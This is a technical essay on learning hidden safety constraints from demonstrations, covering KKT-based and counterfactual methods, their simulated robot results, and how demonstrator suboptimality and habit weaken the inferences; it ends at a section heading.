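If the learner knows the shape of the forbidden region, it can infer that points beyond the ring are forbidden. For example, if the region must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, and two points are forbidden, then so is every point in the box with those two at opposite corners. This is the closure argument from the previous section, applied to forbidden points instead of safe ones.

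The right feature can help even more. In a 2018 test, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground and would slip wherever the slope reached 0.05. The learning algorithm was given the fact that the rule depended only on slope, so it divided the range of possible slopes into cells instead of the map. It recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration, because a better path that the demonstrator did not take over any steep patch was evidence about all ground of that steepness.

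### Using optimality conditions instead of samples

Sampling takes longer as systems get more complicated. In the 2019 experiments, drawing 300,000 trajectories for a point that could move freely in a plane took 11.5 minutes, while drawing 10,000 for a car with a limited turning rate took two hours. The number of grid cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which adds to the computation. An alternative is to skip sampling trajectories that outperform the demonstration and work from the mathematical conditions that an optimal demonstration has to satisfy.

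A driver's choice of speed illustrates the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Suppose a driver who holds a steady speed *v* gets reward 120*v* − *v*², which is highest at *v* = 60. If the driver holds 50, going slightly faster would add reward at a rate of 120 − 2 × 50 = 20, so something must be stopping the driver, and a speed limit of exactly 50 would explain it. If the driver holds 60, the rate is zero, so the driver has no reason to go faster. The limit could then be 60 or 90, or there could be none.

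The general conditions say the same thing for many variables at once. Write the unknown constraint as *g*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0. If no small safe change would improve the trajectory, then, under mild technical conditions, there is a number λₜ for each time step, called a multiplier, such that

∇r(sₜ, aₜ) = λₜ ∇g(sₜ, aₜ) + terms for the dynamics,

λₜ ≥ 0,  g(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0,  λₜ · g(sₜ, aₜ) = 0.

The gradient ∇ points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Apart from the dynamics terms, which account for the effect of each action on later states, the first line means that any change that would increase the reward would also move toward violating the constraint. By the last condition, λₜ can be positive only where *g* = 0, where the demonstrator is at the limit. Everywhere else λₜ is zero, so the constraint drops out of the first line and that step gives no direct evidence about what is forbidden.

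In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), Chou, Ozay and Berenson used these conditions in reverse. Given the demonstrations, the learner looks for constraint parameters and multipliers that satisfy the equations. At each step, either the multiplier or *g* must be zero, and a mixed-integer program handles this choice. The same test for certainty applies. The learner assumes a state is safe, and if no parameters then satisfy the conditions, the state is forbidden. If the learner has the right form of constraint, the true parameters always satisfy the conditions, so anything all the solutions agree on must be true.

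The KKT conditions concern only small changes to a trajectory, so a demonstrator can satisfy them and still miss a much better route on the other side of a building. They are a weaker assumption than the one needed to infer constraints from trajectories better than the demonstrated ones, and the learner can infer less from them. Chou and colleagues prove that anything learnable as forbidden from locally optimal demonstrations is also learnable from globally optimal ones, given every better trajectory. In one of their examples, the demonstrations bend around a box. A forbidden line with no thickness, placed where the paths touch the box, would also satisfy the KKT conditions, so the learner cannot be sure that any area is forbidden. If the demonstrator were globally optimal, the learner could use better trajectories with waypoints behind the line to rule out the possibility that only the line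 is forbidden.

In practice, a learner never has every trajectory that improves on the demonstration, and the KKT method can outperform the sampling method. Chou and colleagues tested both on a simulated bartending arm with seven joints. The constraint had 15 unknown parameters, including the edges of the bar and how close the arm could come to a customer. The KKT method, with its conditions loosened to allow for imperfect movements, recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely from five human demonstrations in virtual reality. The sampling method never learned that the bar top and cabinet were forbidden. It also performed poorly on a simulated quadrotor flying between two buildings, because a quadrotor's momentum makes it hard to alter one state at a time.

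The same work shows that the learner needs some knowledge of what the demonstrator wanted, but not the exact weights for the parts of the task cost. In one test, the cost had 20 unknown weights, and the learner still recovered the whole constraint because every allowed combination penalised long paths. A second test had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible. An obstacle was then no longer necessary to explain a detour, so the learner could not be certain of anything.

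The 2020 method requires a formula for the dynamics and assumes the demonstrator faces no random disturbances. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (2025) extends the approach to a demonstrator who plans for the worst possible noise. The learner sees several runs of the same control policy from the same start, differing only in the noise.

### CF-KKT: counterfactuals from safe data

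Zhang and colleagues removed the need for a dynamics formula. Their learner trains a neural network on the transitions recorded in the safe demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action, then uses this network in place of the true dynamics.

In the simpler of the two settings, the learner is given a formula for the constraint with one unknown number, and it recovers that number from the KKT conditions and a single demonstration. The comparison method, ICSDICE, also learns from a fixed set of recordings, but it needs additional recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint.

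| Simulated system | Unknown number | True value | KKT with learned dynamics | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | squared radius of a no-go zone | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | squared radius of a no-go zone | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | lowest permitted position | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | lowest permitted position | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The large error on BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot, occurs with a demonstration that fits the KKT conditions poorly. The program accepts only limits that the demonstration respects, so the robot cannot have gone below −2.05. The robot stopped well short of the true limit, and the learner used that stopping point as its estimate. This estimate is too cautious by 0.95, whereas the ICSDICE estimate would let the robot go almost one unit past the true limit.

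In the harder setting, the learner has no formula, so a second neural network represents the constraint. The KKT conditions apply only at the demonstrated states, so on their own they give such a flexible model little guidance elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT) again uses trajectories that score better than the demonstrations, but generates them inside the learned model, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe one.

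1. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random changes to the actions, in 64 different ways, and let the learned dynamics predict where each version leads.
3. Score each version by its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its final state. Score the original actions in the same way.
4. Keep the versions that beat the original, and train the constraint network to give them a high average value, meaning forbidden.
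5. At the same time, train it to satisfy the KKT conditions on the demonstrations and to treat the demonstrated states as permitted.

The estimate of future reward in step 3 prevents a false inference. A driver who accelerates towards a dead end gains for a few seconds and loses later. Without the estimate, a learner that saw a driver hold back would wrongly conclude that a rule had kept the driver from accelerating.

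A lemma justifies the selection in step 4. It assumes that the demonstrator is globally optimal, that the dynamics are exact, and that the value of the final state is the most reward any safe continuation could earn from there (minus infinity if there is none). Under these assumptions, a version that scores higher than the demonstrator's own actions must violate the constraint in at least one step. Otherwise, following that version and then continuing safely from its final state would produce a safe trajectory better than the optimal one. This is the inference that a higher-reward trajectory must be unsafe, applied to a stretch of the route.

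The lemma doesn't identify which step was unsafe, and CF-KKT handles this old difficulty only roughly. It raises the average over the whole stretch, so every step gets some of the blame. Zhang and colleagues checked the selected stretches against the true constraints of five simulated robots. For every robot, at least 92 per cent of the stretches contained a violation, so the selection worked well even with a learned model. Between 75 and 100 per cent of the individual states were truly forbidden, depending on the robot. For HalfCheetah, whose constraint concerns position, none of the selected stretches was in violation at its first step, but 83 per cent were at the last. Training therefore pushed the network towards forbidding early steps that were in fact permitted.

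The first test of the complete method used four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. Each score was the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions, divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425, although ICSDICE had extra data that could include violations. The scores are somewhat inflated for all the methods because the evaluation always counted the 15 per cent of the map with the highest values as forbidden, so a method had to find the right places but didn't have to work out how large the forbidden region was.

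A planner steering through the mazes spent 4 to 9 per cent of its time steps in forbidden areas when it used maps learned by CF-KKT, and 14 to 21 per cent when it used maps learned by ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent as much as 6 per cent there in one maze, because the controller clipped corners.

Violations also fell on all five robots, by 35 to 97 per cent relative to ICSDICE. The largest drop was for an ant-like robot with a speed limit, from 87.5 violating steps in 1,000 to 2.8. The smallest was for HalfCheetah, from 83 to 54.3, which is still a lot for a safety constraint. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint from safe data alone, but they also used the possibly unsafe recordings to train the evaluated policies, after removing the transitions that the constraint rejected.

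They also trained the constraint network on each source of evidence separately. With counterfactuals alone, it ranked forbidden states above permitted ones well, but it rejected every transition in the test data, including the safe ones. With the KKT conditions on the demonstrations alone, it was too permissive for four of the five robots, and its ranking was close to chance for the same number. The network learned from the forgone gains in which direction the forbidden states lay, but it needed the demonstrated states to learn where they began. When it was trained on both, the share of transitions it accepted differed from the true share by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the counterfactuals alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

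## How suboptimality weakens the evidence

Inferring constraints from forgone gains assumes that the demonstrator would have taken any permitted gain. If the demonstrator sometimes wastes time, the learner needs some idea of how much time it wastes and why.

### A limit on wasted cost

Suppose a demonstration has task cost *c*, the best safe behaviour for the same task has the unknown cost *c*\*, and the learner knows that *c* is at most (1+δ) times *c*\*. Dividing by (1+δ) gives

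c\* ≥ c / (1+δ).

No safe trajectory costs less than *c*\*. So any trajectory that costs less than *c*/(1+δ), joins the same start and goal, and obeys the known rules must break the unknown rule. A trajectory that costs *c*/(1+δ) or more could be the best safe one, and the demonstration would still be within the bound.

In the shortcut example, the demonstrated route takes 12 minutes and the shortcut takes 10. With δ = 0.1 the cut-off is 12/1.1, or about 10.9 minutes, so the shortcut is forbidden. With δ = 0.2 the cut-off is exactly 10 minutes. The shortcut is no longer below it, so for this or any larger δ the learner can't tell whether the shortcut is safe. Watching the same trip again makes no difference, because the bound allows the demonstrator to waste the same two minutes every time.

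The bound most weakens the evidence from changing a single waypoint, which was the most useful before. Such a change locates the constraint violation at one place, but it usually saves little, and the bound applies to the whole trip. In the earlier example, moving one waypoint shortened a path by 0.83 units. With δ = 0.1, a saving must exceed one eleventh of the demonstration's total cost to prove that the cheaper path is unsafe, so this one is conclusive only if the whole demonstrated path is shorter than about 9.1 units. On a path of 20 units, the demonstrator could have lost 0.83 units through carelessness.

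A slower demonstration gives a stronger result if the bound still holds. Two demonstrations of the same task that cost 11 and 12, both with δ = 0.1, give cut-offs of 10 and 10.9. The slower one rules out more because even that trip must be within 10 per cent of the best. But it is also more likely to have broken the bound, so a learner with the wrong δ will draw its strongest conclusions from the demonstrations least likely to justify them.

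### The 2018 driving-simulator test

Chou and colleagues point out that keeping only the trajectories below the cut-off may leave little to learn from when δ is large. Their alternative is to give each lower-cost trajectory a probability *p* of being unsafe. The value O(*z*) of each grid cell then becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the condition for a lower-cost trajectory becomes

Σ O(z) ≥ p over the cells on the trajectory.

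If a trajectory is unsafe with probability *p*, the expected number of forbidden cells on it is at least *p*, because an unsafe trajectory contains at least one. This expected number is the sum of the probabilities that each cell on the trajectory is forbidden. Setting *p* = 1 recovers the original condition, except that cells may now take fractional values.

They tried this with human drivers, who steered a simulated car around a box and between some trees. For a demonstration of cost *c*, the learner treated every trajectory that cost less than 0.9*c* as certainly unsafe, which corresponds to δ of about 0.11. Between 0.9*c* and *c*, the probability that a trajectory was unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0. In our example, the demonstration costs 12 and the threshold is 10.8, so the shortcut at 10 would be certainly unsafe, and a route that cost 11.4 would have a one-half probability of being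 unsafe.

The learned map had the largest error of any experiment in the paper, which Chou and colleagues expected because the schedule can mislabel trajectories. They based the schedule on their own beliefs and did not estimate it from the drivers' records. The test therefore shows that the method can run on imperfect human data, but not that 0.9 was the right figure. The formal guarantee was also very loose because its margin had to cover up to 19.1 seconds of driving.

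A map of separate cell probabilities also doesn't show how the errors are correlated. If a driver swung wide around the box through inattention, the sampled trajectories that cut closer may all be safe. The learner would then be wrong about the whole strip beside the box rather than a few scattered cells.

Later methods do not necessarily handle suboptimal demonstrations better. CF-KKT, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, does not allow for this kind of waste. If a simulated variation beats the demonstration only because it corrects a mistake, the constraint network still learns to reject it.

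### Random choice

With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, evidence no longer vanishes at a cut-off. Suppose that the long route and the shortcut are the only two routes and that the demonstrator prefers lower cost, with β measured per minute. If the shortcut is forbidden, the demonstrator takes the long route for certain. If it is permitted, the probability of the long route is

exp(−12β) / (exp(−12β) + exp(−10β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2β)).

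The long route is therefore 1 + exp(2β) times as likely to be seen if the shortcut is forbidden as if it is permitted. The learner multiplies its prior odds by this likelihood ratio, which is about 8.4 at β = 1. A learner that began with even odds would then be 89 per cent sure that the shortcut is forbidden. If only one place in a hundred is forbidden and the learner starts with a prior of 1 per cent, the same observation makes it only 8 per cent sure. Three independent trips by the long route multiply the odds by about 590 and make it 86 per cent sure.

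Trips without the shortcut are informative even if the demonstrator has no preference for it. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random between the permitted routes, so they would take a permitted shortcut half the time. Each trip without it still favours "forbidden" by 2 to 1, and ten such trips do so by 1,024 to 1.

More generally, let *q* be the probability that the demonstrator would take the shortcut if it were permitted. Each independent trip without it then has a likelihood ratio of

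1 / (1 − q).

An optimal demonstrator has *q* = 1, so the ratio is infinite and one trip is conclusive. The coin-tosser has *q* = ½, which gives a ratio of 2. With a hundred other safe routes to choose from, a random chooser would take the shortcut only once in 101 trips, and the ratio would drop to 1.01. Random choices are therefore good evidence only when there are few options.

This formula also shows that a more rational demonstrator is not always more informative. If another road between the same two points had a cost of 15, a demonstrator who never wastes time would not take it, whether or not it was permitted. The table compares each road with the demonstrated route of cost 12, as if those were the only two options.

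| β (per minute) | Ratio for the road that costs 10 | Ratio for the road that costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 1.05 |
| no mistakes | infinite | 1 |

At β = 0.1, ten trips that avoid the slow road favour the hypothesis that the road is forbidden by about 250 to 1. At β = 1, they favour it by less than 2 to 1. This difference could matter on a later task in which the slow road becomes the quickest route.

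Something similar happens when the reward is unknown. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that in some decision problems a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about the reward, because they take the same action under every candidate reward. A Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies the reward completely in those problems. How often they take the action depends on how much better it is than the alternatives, so someone who knows the frequencies can infer the reward.

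They also simulated a driver merging into traffic. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four candidate rewards led to much the same merge, so a learner gained almost no information about which reward the driver had (0.004 units, out of a possible 1.39). When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, and the learner gained 0.696 units. In both cases the learner knew exactly how many steps ahead the driver planned. Behaviour can therefore be informative because it is bad, but a demonstrator who has to stay safe cannot provide information by driving off the road.

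### Why the demonstrator fell short

Boltzmann rationality assumes that a driver chooses independently on each trip. But a driver who learned the long route years ago and has never reconsidered it will take it whether the shortcut is permitted or forbidden. For this driver, *q* = 0 and the ratio is 1, so even a thousand trips provide no evidence about whether the shortcut is forbidden.

Even a small chance of habit limits what repetition can establish. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the driver is bound by habit, and otherwise the driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If the shortcut is permitted, the probability of seeing the long route *n* times in a row is

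0.1 + 0.9 × 0.119ⁿ.

The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this number. It is 4.8 after one trip and 9.8 after three, and it never exceeds 10. A learner that ignores the possibility of habit would compute a ratio of 1.7 billion after ten trips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions this failure in earlier work on rewards, where repeated suboptimal actions misled learners that assumed noisy rationality. Watching ten different drivers gives better evidence than watching one driver ten times, as long as they didn't all pick up the habit from the same navigation app.

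Random slips are the least troublesome cause of suboptimality. They can make a safe shortcut look forbidden for a while, but the demonstrator eventually takes it, and one safe use proves it is permitted. At β = 1, the chance that a permitted shortcut goes unused is 12 per cent after one trip and under 0.2 per cent after three.

Limited skill is harder to classify. A driver who is slow on every road still saves time by taking the shortcut, so slowness alone doesn't keep the learner from seeing that the shortcut is permitted. But the learner can go wrong if it compares the driver's actual time on one road with an ideal time on another. Suppose a driver takes 12 minutes on a road that an expert covers in 10. A road that takes the expert 11 minutes then looks like a faster route the driver passed up, although it would have taken this driver 13.2 minutes at the same relative pace. Limited skill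 also misleads the learner when a driver can't manage a tight bend on the shortcut and so avoids it on every trip. The learner will infer that the shortcut is prohibited, and a more capable vehicle that follows this inferred rule will avoid the shortcut unnecessarily.

Ignorance of an option has the same effect as habit. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated agent that plans only a few steps ahead on a grid. The agent heads for the nearest reward and never notices a larger one. An observer who assumes the agent considered every option will look for something that kept it away from the larger reward, and a forbidden area in between would explain its choice.

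An underconfident agent in the same grid overestimates its chance of slipping and makes a long loop around penalties it would probably never have hit. To a constraint learner, the loop looks like evidence that the forbidden area is larger than it is. Another agent knows that it gives in to temptation, so it takes a longer and more dangerous path to avoid passing a small reward where it would stop. A learner could easily conclude that the ground beside the small reward is forbidden.

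Excess caution is the hardest of these causes to tell apart from a real constraint. Habits and blind spots tend to concern particular places, so they show up as oddities when the demonstrator goes somewhere new. But a driver who keeps a three-second gap where the rule requires two does so everywhere. All of that driver's trips fit a three-second rule, and no change of destination will reveal the difference. The mistake usually makes the learner slower without making it less safe, but if a cautious driver never uses the hard shoulder, a learner that takes it to be forbidden has one less way to avoid a stopped lorry.

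So noise produces false prohibitions that further trips by the same demonstrator will correct, while the other causes produce false prohibitions that can last indefinitely. The distinction had large effects in Chan and colleagues' simulations of reward learning. When the learner modelled a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise. In the habit calculation above, too, including the possibility of habit matters more than getting its probability exactly right. The ratio is capped at 20 if the chance of habit is 5 per cent and at 5 if it is 20 per cent, both far below 1.7 billion.

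### Assuming too much or too little optimality

A learner that overestimates the demonstrator infers constraints that don't exist. Suppose the shortcut is safe and the driver sometimes wastes 20 per cent, but the learner assumes δ = 0.1. Its cut-off is then 10.9, so it wrongly marks the shortcut as forbidden and treats that conclusion as certain. A learner that underestimates the demonstrator misses real constraints. If the driver never wastes more than 5 per cent, the shortcut really is forbidden, but a learner that assumes δ = 0.25 has a cut-off of 9.6 and draws no conclusion.

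The probabilistic version fails in the same two directions, but more gradually. Suppose the true β is 0.1 and the learner assumes 1. After three trips by the long route, the learner favours "forbidden" by 590 to 1, when the evidence warrants only 11 to 1. A demonstrator with β = 0.1 would take the long route three times in a row in about 9 per cent of cases even if the shortcut were permitted.

Methods based on local optimality conditions are especially prone to infer constraints that don't exist. In the earlier speed example, the driver who held 50 instead of 60 gave up less than 3 per cent of the highest possible reward. There may be no speed limit, and the driver may not care about the last 3 per cent. But if the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions are assumed to hold exactly, a steady 50 implies a limit of exactly 50. Reward changes slowly near its peak, so a demonstrator whose reward is nearly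 optimal can behave in a way that is far from optimal, and these methods use the behaviour to locate the constraint.

An invented prohibition is also easier for the learner to discover than a missed one, because a single safe demonstration through the place disproves it. When a new demonstration passes through a cell marked as forbidden, Chou and colleagues' program discards the supposedly unsafe trajectory that led to the mark. A missed prohibition never causes a contradiction, because safe demonstrators stay out of the place and the learner already thinks they might be doing so for no reason.

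A generous δ therefore helps avoid false claims about what is forbidden. Raising δ never makes a true bound false, since a demonstrator who is within 5 per cent of the best is also within 50 per cent. But the learner can't assume that the places it hasn't ruled out are safe. As δ grows, it can rule out fewer places, so more of those that remain may be forbidden.

### Can the learner work out how suboptimal the demonstrator is?

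Behaviour can reveal a lower limit on waste. If the same driver makes the same trip twice, once at a cost of 10.5 and once at 12, then the best safe cost is at most 10.5, so the waste on the slower trip was at least 14 per cent, which rules out any smaller δ. But no set of trips can give an upper limit in this way, because there may always be a better safe route that nobody took.

The learner can also estimate β from choices between routes it already knows are safe. If a driver takes a route of cost 12 three times as often as one of cost 13, then exp(β) = 3 and β is about 1.1. This estimate requires no assumptions about the shortcut, but applying it to the shortcut assumes that the driver treats the shortcut as one more option of the same sort. That assumption may be wrong, because a driver may choose sensibly between two familiar roads without knowing that a third exists.

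Armstrong and Mindermann show that this gap is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume that the learner observes all of the person's behaviour, but nothing else. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. To prove this, they choose the "indifferent planner", which ignores the reward and always does what the person was observed to do, like the driver with a fixed habit.

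Their argument carries over to constraints with one change. Suppose the reward is known and the constraint is unknown. The long route could then come from an optimal planner with the shortcut forbidden or from an indifferent planner with nothing forbidden. The demonstrations can be explained this way under any constraint they satisfy, but not under one they violate, because the learner assumes that the demonstrator is safe. In the reward problem, the observed behaviour fits even the exact reverse of the true reward, paired with a planner that seeks the worst outcome, whereas the safety assumption in the constraint problem rules out a demonstrator who seeks violations. The learner is therefore in the same position as when there was no limit on waste, and loses only its evidence about what is forbidden.

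Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not lead a learner to the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given pair of planner and reward. They show that in any reasonable programming language, the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere is close to the simplest pair that fits. They argue that a pair people would find reasonable is much more complex, since it has to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational or desirable, which it cannot deduce from observation. The assumption that the demonstrator is safe is an example.

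The second half of this argument was offered as a conjecture and is open to dispute. If goals and planning actually generate a person's behaviour, a reasonable account of that person can be very complex and still be the shortest program for the behaviour. The indifferent planner would then be slightly longer, because it would have to contain the reasonable account to reproduce the behaviour. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and one could equally well put everything into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, yet a preference for simple theories seems to work well in physics.

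For a learner of constraints, I think the comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. A theory that fits past observations by brute force can fail on the next experiment, but the habit and prohibition accounts of the driver may make the same predictions about everything the driver will ever do, and differ only about what the learner may do. The true account might be the simplest explanation of a complete record of human behaviour, but that doesn't help a learner with a few dozen recordings, because "always goes this way" is about as simple as any explanation of one driver and one shortcut.

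Shah and colleagues used such assumptions to try to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the learner knows the reward in some tasks and can study the person's biases there first. In their 2019 experiments, learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that represented the planner was less accurate than an exact planning algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the gain.

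The second of their options suggests a practical test for constraints. The learner first watches the demonstrator on tasks where the learner already knows every rule, so it can calculate the best safe cost and measure the waste directly. If it watches 19 such tasks and sets δ to the largest waste it saw, the waste on another task drawn from the same mix has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding δ. The difficulty is that new tasks may not come from the same mix. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and a driver may well behave differently near a real hazard than on an empty practice course. Driving efficiently on familiar roads also doesn't show that the driver knows about the shortcut.

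### Several demonstrators with known bounds

A learner may know that some demonstrators are better than others. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and young talents. In their problem, the reward is unknown, one expert is optimal, and the learner has an upper bound on how much reward each of the others loses. They ask when the suboptimal experts narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations.

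A suboptimal expert can help a lot if it acts differently from the optimal expert and is known to lose little by doing so. An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds nothing, and neither does a loss bound so loose that every policy meets it, such as a bound of 10 or more when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the optimal expert takes action 1 and a second expert takes action 2 in the same state, with a loss of at most 0.3. The optimal expert shows that action 1 is at least as good as action 2, and the second shows that it is better by no more than 0.3, when otherwise the difference could have been anything up to 1.

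This carries over to constraints only in part. If the learner has the task cost and an optimal demonstration, it can compute *c*\* and infer that every lower-cost trajectory is forbidden. A suboptimal demonstration of the same task gives a cut-off of *c*/(1+δ), which is never higher than *c*\*, so it rules out no further trajectories. It helps only by showing that certain places are permitted, which may reveal which cell on a forbidden shortcut violates the constraint.

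A learner that doesn't know the reward faces a different obstacle. Poiani and colleagues' result directly limits the value only of actions that a suboptimal expert takes and the optimal expert does not. Safe demonstrators never take forbidden actions, so the result can't directly show whether an action that none of them took was forbidden or merely unattractive. To tell the difference, the learner would need features that link the reward of that action to the rewards of actions that some demonstrator did take.

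In most practical cases, no demonstrator is optimal. The learner can calculate a cut-off for each demonstration of the task and keep the highest. A route of cost 12 with δ = 0.2 gives a cut-off of 10, which is too low to show that the shortcut is forbidden. A second driver's route of cost 11.5 with δ = 0.05 raises the cut-off to 10.95, which is high enough.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work out the corresponding theory for rewards. Each demonstrator comes with a declared bound on its suboptimality, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. It is sure to shrink if the new bound is smaller than α/*N*, where *N* is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of its discounted time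 that the new one spends outside them. This is because one possible reward, with rewards scaled to add up to 1 over all pairs, assigns 1/*N* to each pair visited so far and 0 to the rest. Under this reward all the earlier demonstrators are optimal, so they cannot rule it out, but the new demonstrator falls short of the optimum by α/*N*, which is more than its bound allows. With 20 pairs visited and 40 per cent of the time spent elsewhere, the new bound has to be below 0.02 to meet the condition. This is a tight bound, but the condition is only sufficient, so a looser one may also work.

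They also prove that the learner can recover the right set of rewards from demonstrators who are all far from optimal, if the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour and their actual losses are close to the declared bounds. Recovery then depends on how accurately the learner knows the suboptimality, not on how small it is. Methods that fit a single probability model or a ranking to all the demonstrators can do worse. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct cases in which both kinds of method keep a fixed error, however close the demonstrators come to the optimum.

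The point about accuracy holds for constraints too. If the learner knew that a route of cost 12 was exactly 20 per cent above the best safe cost, it could infer that *c*\* is 10, just as it could from an optimal demonstration. Knowing the minimum level of waste can even show that a route is permitted. If the driver is known to waste between 15 and 25 per cent, *c*\* lies between 9.6 and 10.4, so some safe route costs no more than 10.4. If the shortcut is the only route that cheap, it must be safe, although nobody has taken it.

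This inference is much riskier than the usual one, because an error leads the learner into danger rather than just onto a longer route. If the driver had in fact wasted only 5 per cent, the best safe route would cost 11.4, the shortcut would be forbidden, and the learner would have wrongly concluded that the shortcut was safe.

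## Why many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Knowing only that the demonstrator was safe does not rule out any hard constraint that permits everything the demonstrator did. These constraints range from one that forbids nothing to one that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do.

Knowing how well the demonstrator performs removes constraints only from the permissive end. Suppose that some set of forbidden places explains why a driver took the long route. Now forbid one more place that the driver never visited. The long route is still safe and has fewer safe competitors than before, so it is at least as close to the best safe route as it was. The larger set therefore explains the trip too, whether the driver is assumed to be optimal or only within a bound δ of the best. As a result, "everything undemonstrated is forbidden" survives any number of demonstrations. (The exception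 is a learner that knows the driver wastes at least a certain amount, since forbidding more places can make the driver look too efficient.)

### Counting the constraints in a small grid

Chou and colleagues counted the constraints that remained consistent with the demonstrations in a five-by-five grid, where a traveller can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. Each task is to take the shortest path from a start to a goal without entering a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible sets of forbidden cells. The learner receives four demonstrations one at a time and, for each, lists every shorter path between the same start and goal, which is feasible in a grid this small.

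| Demonstrations | Forbidden sets that fit, from safety alone | Forbidden sets that fit, using shorter paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Each newly visited cell halves the number in the middle column. After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which gives 2⁸ = 256 sets. The shorter paths reduce this to three. Adding unvisited cells to a set that fits always gives another set that fits, so the three must be the full set of eight and two sets that each leave out a different cell. The learner can therefore deduce that six of the cells are forbidden, along with at least one of the other two.

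The third and fourth demonstrations each cross two new cells, which divides both columns by four. The shorter paths those two travellers did not take added no information, so all the evidence about what is forbidden came from the first two demonstrations.

More demonstrations of such tasks would not resolve the uncertainty about the two cells. Chou and colleagues point out that, whatever the start and goal, no path shorter than the demonstration passes through only one of them. Both cells are part of the U and lie in its outer shell. A learner can only ever be sure about cells in that shell, and it may not be able to identify even those.

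This uncertainty matters little if the learner only looks for shortest paths between other cells, because it can treat the two cells as forbidden without lengthening its paths. But if a later task is to collect a parcel from one of the two cells, the learner has to know which one is forbidden.

The count of three also depends on the demonstrators being optimal. Suppose a traveller crosses the grid along one row, and the middle cell of the row is forbidden. Going round it diagonally increases the path length from 4 to 4.83. If travellers may take paths up to 21 per cent longer than necessary, the learner can conclude nothing from this detour. As the allowed waste δ grows, fewer of the shorter paths count as evidence, and the count climbs from 3 back towards 256.

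### Places nobody wanted to enter

Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether a place is forbidden if no demonstrator had a reason to go there. Efficient drivers stay out of a quarry that would add 20 minutes to the trip, whether or not a rule forbids entering it. The learner needs to know whether that rule exists when someone asks it to fetch gravel from the quarry.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that it is reasonable to infer that places no expert visited are unsafe. The inference works in their simulations because the researchers put the forbidden regions where the robots would earn rewards. For example, one robot earns reward for the distance it covers and can run backwards more easily than forwards, but a constraint stops it from going far backwards. Without the constraint it would have gone there,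 so the fact that it didn't is evidence of the constraint. Ordinary driving records aren't designed this way, so a place may be unvisited only because drivers had no reason to go there.

### Limits nobody reached

A limit does not affect the demonstrations if something else keeps the demonstrator within it, because its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker multiplier is then zero at every step.

A stricter rule can hide a looser one. Suppose a bridge can carry 10 tonnes, but the only lane leading to it has a limit of 7.5 tonnes. Hauliers who would like to carry 12 tonnes load their lorries to exactly 7.5, so the learner can tell that some rule stops them there, but not whether it belongs to the lane or the bridge. If it belongs to the lane, the bridge's own limit could be 8 tonnes or 40. The learner would need to know that limit before sending a heavier lorry to the bridge by a new road.

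Zhang and colleagues built a preference for tight limits into CF-KKT, their method for learning a neural-network constraint from safe data. The learned constraint function is zero exactly at the limit, and the training objective penalises its absolute value at the demonstrated states. This favours limits close to those states, although a looser limit may fit the demonstrations equally well.

### Different numbers for the same rule

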